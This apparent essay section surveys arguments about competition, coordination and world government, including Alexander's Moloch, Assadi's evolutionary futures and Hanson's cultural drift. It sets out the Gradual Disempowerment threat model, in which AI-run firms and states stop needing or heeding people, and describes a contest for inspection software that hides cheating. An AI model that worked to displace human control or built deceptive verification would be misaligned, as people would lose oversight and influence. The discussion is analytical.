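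| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who removes his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If every farmer removes his filter, each one's profit falls from $700 to nothing. A voluntary pact may not help, because each farmer would rather free ride on the others. Alexander calls this example the core of his objection to libertarianism.

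A society could try to protect its values by force, but Alexander expects it would lose to foreign rivals that don't restrain themselves in this way. He puts his hope in a "Gardener," a power above the competition that promotes human values, similar to Bostrom's singleton.

A market-friendly reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, points out that people usually deal with one another many times. Suppose the farmers agree that if anyone removes a filter, they will all remove theirs for good. Cheating then earns a farmer an extra $299 once and costs him $700 every month afterward, so even an impatient farmer would keep his filter. With a thousand farms, though, the agreement could easily break down. If each filter has a one in 1,000 chance per month of failing or being switched off, the chance that all of them run for even a month is about 37 percent. Repeated dealings are a good reason to expect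 cooperation in small groups whose members can watch and forgive one another, but a much weaker reason to expect it across the whole world.

The same reply argues that competition is rarely so fierce that a firm must cut every possible cost to survive. For example, PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com merged in 2000 when they feared that a financial crash would ruin them both before either had won. The example is awkward for opponents of a singleton, because a merger ends competition between firms by putting them under one management.

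### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. He leaves open whether the direction is bad.

His main historical case is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they grew more numerous and usually won when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* blames this on ignorance about diet and a taste for war, and says the ideal choice would have been to farm, eat well and not fight. But a peaceful, well-fed group could still have lost its land to a larger, hungrier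 one.

Competition seems weaker than this in modern life. Many countries restrict nuclear power although more energy would strengthen their economies, and religions have kept their distinctive rules for centuries. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure may not last. If resources are limited, growth must end someday, and population could then rise until most people are poor. Technology also now changes too quickly for any one set of customs to win before conditions change again, but one may win if invention slows down.

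He thinks three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong coordination among separate powers, or a defense so much stronger than attack that a community can ignore its rivals. If the outcome is certain without any of these, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives all three conditions a 50 percent chance must give the outcome at least a 12.5 percent chance. To get below 1 percent, they would have to be about 79 percent sure of each condition in turn, or almost certain of one. Assadi gives no estimates of his own and wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. He is right about that if the outcome is certain when all three conditions fail. But countries have kept many burdensome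 customs for centuries with none of the three in place, so competition may sometimes be too weak or too slow to produce that outcome.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this worry to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the world without any machine rebelling. In their view, markets and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does all this work better, companies that insist on human oversight will lose to companies that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens.

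Each loss of human influence makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people become richer but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

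Their argument also weakens the libertarian case for exit. If machines earn nearly all of a ruler's revenue, he loses little when ordinary people emigrate, and only the owners of the machines can bargain with him. Oil-rich countries offer some support for this, since many of their rulers rely on oil revenue and few hold free elections. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. People in Hanson's em economy, where wages fall to subsistence, would likewise own property they had little power to defend.

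*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios like these assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could persuade voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted. The restrictions would have to come early and survive heavy lobbying, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind.

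### What competition has already produced

Libertarian economists can answer that nobody planned the Industrial Revolution either. Competition among firms and countries did much to give people the long lives, education and leisure that Bostrom wants to protect. A world council of foragers would probably have banned farming, and humanity would then have had no cities, universities or modern medicine.

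Bostrom thinks luck may explain much of such a record, since only planets where life survived have anyone to look back on it. His point is a good reason not to treat the survival of life as proof that evolution is safe, but it is a much weaker objection to markets, because we can compare countries. North and South Korea shared a culture until 1945, and only the South, whose firms competed for customers around the world, became rich. But those firms needed healthy, educated workers, and AI might remove that need.

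People who fear that competition will change human values also have to say whose values should stay. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A medieval bishop might consider today's Europe a catastrophe. If that change was acceptable, we cannot condemn our descendants' world merely because they no longer share our values. Hanson asks readers to judge the em world from the ems' point of view for much the same reason. This reply is strong as long as the descendants are conscious and like their lives, but it doesn't help with Bostrom's first scenario, in which nobody would be conscious.

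A singleton would have to decide which lives are worthwhile, and its rulers would probably choose their own values. One founded in 1700 might have protected slavery and punished heresy for as long as it lasted. Bostrom answers that a singleton could permit experiments and step in only when one threatened its constitution, but its officials would judge what counted as a threat. AI might preserve a singleton's founding values as exactly as it could preserve a tyrant's instructions. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future, even if only "some group of humans" had chosen the goals and everyone born later had to live with them.

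### Hanson's fear of too little competition

Hanson has recently come to think that the world has too little competition between cultures. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer quickly enough for its speed. Likewise, cultures stay viable only if there are enough different ones, and enough pressure on those with bad customs, to keep up with changes in the world and in people's norms.

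He argues that three centuries ago humanity had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in a slowly changing world. War, famine or disease destroyed those whose customs did not work, and their neighbors replaced them. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth now protect failing cultures, while activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He calls the result cultural drift, and it affects norms that people can hardly change on their own. Technology and business keep improving because a firm can still try a new machine by itself.

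His best evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates, since healthy species do not normally shrink in times of peace and plenty. If the trend continues, he expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double about every twenty years and could dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of two million would reach eight billion after 12 doublings, or 240 years.

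A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts this projection because so much can happen in 50 or 100 years. If the groups doubled only every forty years, they would need nearly five centuries. Another reader asked Hanson why he was worried at all, since large religious families are the sort of selection he says is missing. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that the winners would build a new rich and peaceful world culture, which would eventually drift too.

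Low birth rates also have simpler explanations. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson lists nine, including contraception, longer education, and pensions that replace children as security in old age. He replies that healthy cultural evolution would correct such problems sooner. He estimates that this process has slowed by a factor of about 5.5, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. But the 5.5 is the median answer from five chatbots, which is hardly evidence. Contraception and schooling reached most countries within a few generations, so birth rates might have fallen almost everywhere even if the world had kept thousands of separate cultures.

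If Hanson is right, a world government would be dangerous because it could remove the cultural variety that remains. But the elite culture he describes spread across about 200 independent countries, helped by the trade, travel and migration that libertarians favor. Keeping countries separate may therefore do little to keep cultures different. He admits that splitting the world into insular groups would slow innovation, and that bringing back poverty, war and disease would do severe harm.

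Bostrom and Hanson agree that the customs people like best may not be the ones that last, though Bostrom fears too much selection and Hanson fears too little. Hanson argues that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything else it cares about. Bostrom would reply that survival is not enough. He writes that if a plague killed every mammal, its victory would not be good.

### Restraint without a single ruler

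Competition can be restrained in several ways without a world government, and the simplest for the polluted lake is to give it an owner. Each $300 filter saves the farms a total of $1,000, so an owner who required filters could collect up to $700,000 a month in rent from farms that would otherwise earn nothing. If there were many lakes, their owners would have to compete for farmers and could not treat them too badly. But a court has to protect the owner's rights, and no court can force a great power to obey. It is also hard to see how anyone could own the atmosphere, let alone the future of conscious life.

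The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, found a solution without an owner or outside police. Assadi describes how, in the 1970s, they limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, and assigned the spots by lot. Each day, everyone moved over by one spot. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

An agreement also does not have to include everyone. If *m* of the thousand fish farms promise to use filters, each member earns *m* − 300 dollars and each outsider earns *m*. Once 301 farms join, members earn more than they would if every farm polluted. To discourage cheating, each member could deposit more money than it would gain by breaking its promise, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for climate treaties.

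Under a pact of 600 farms, members would earn $300 a month and outsiders $600. Members can accept this if they only want a decent income. But if the outsiders spend their extra profit on buying members' farms, the pact will shrink until it fails, which is Bostrom's objection to restraint by one country. Members could cancel the outsiders' advantage by charging them $300 a month to sell fish in the members' markets, but only as long as the outsiders needed those markets.

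Agreements between rivals also need inspections, which can go wrong. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for warhead-inspection software that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons. Assadi is therefore wary of confident predictions that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by showing one another their code.

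A federation could enforce a few common rules, such as a limit on working hours, and leave everything else to its members. The United States was a loose federation from 1781 to 1789, and Assadi is unsure whether to call it one state or many. Its Congress could not levy taxes, and the states soon replaced it with a stronger government. A worldwide federation would face the same problem. If it could reliably stop any member from gaining an advantage by breaking the rules, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though perhaps a very limited one.

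Strong defenses would make agreement unnecessary. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept foraging for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them. If future technology protected communities as well as the sea once did, people could spend their wealth on music or prayer without fear of their neighbors. But the same defenses would protect cruel rulers, as nuclear weapons may already do in North Korea.

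Assadi thinks encouraging agreements among separate powers may be more promising than working for a world government, which could become a tyranny. He is not sure either would achieve much, because deliberate efforts to change the course of history may have little effect if competition shapes it as strongly as he fears.
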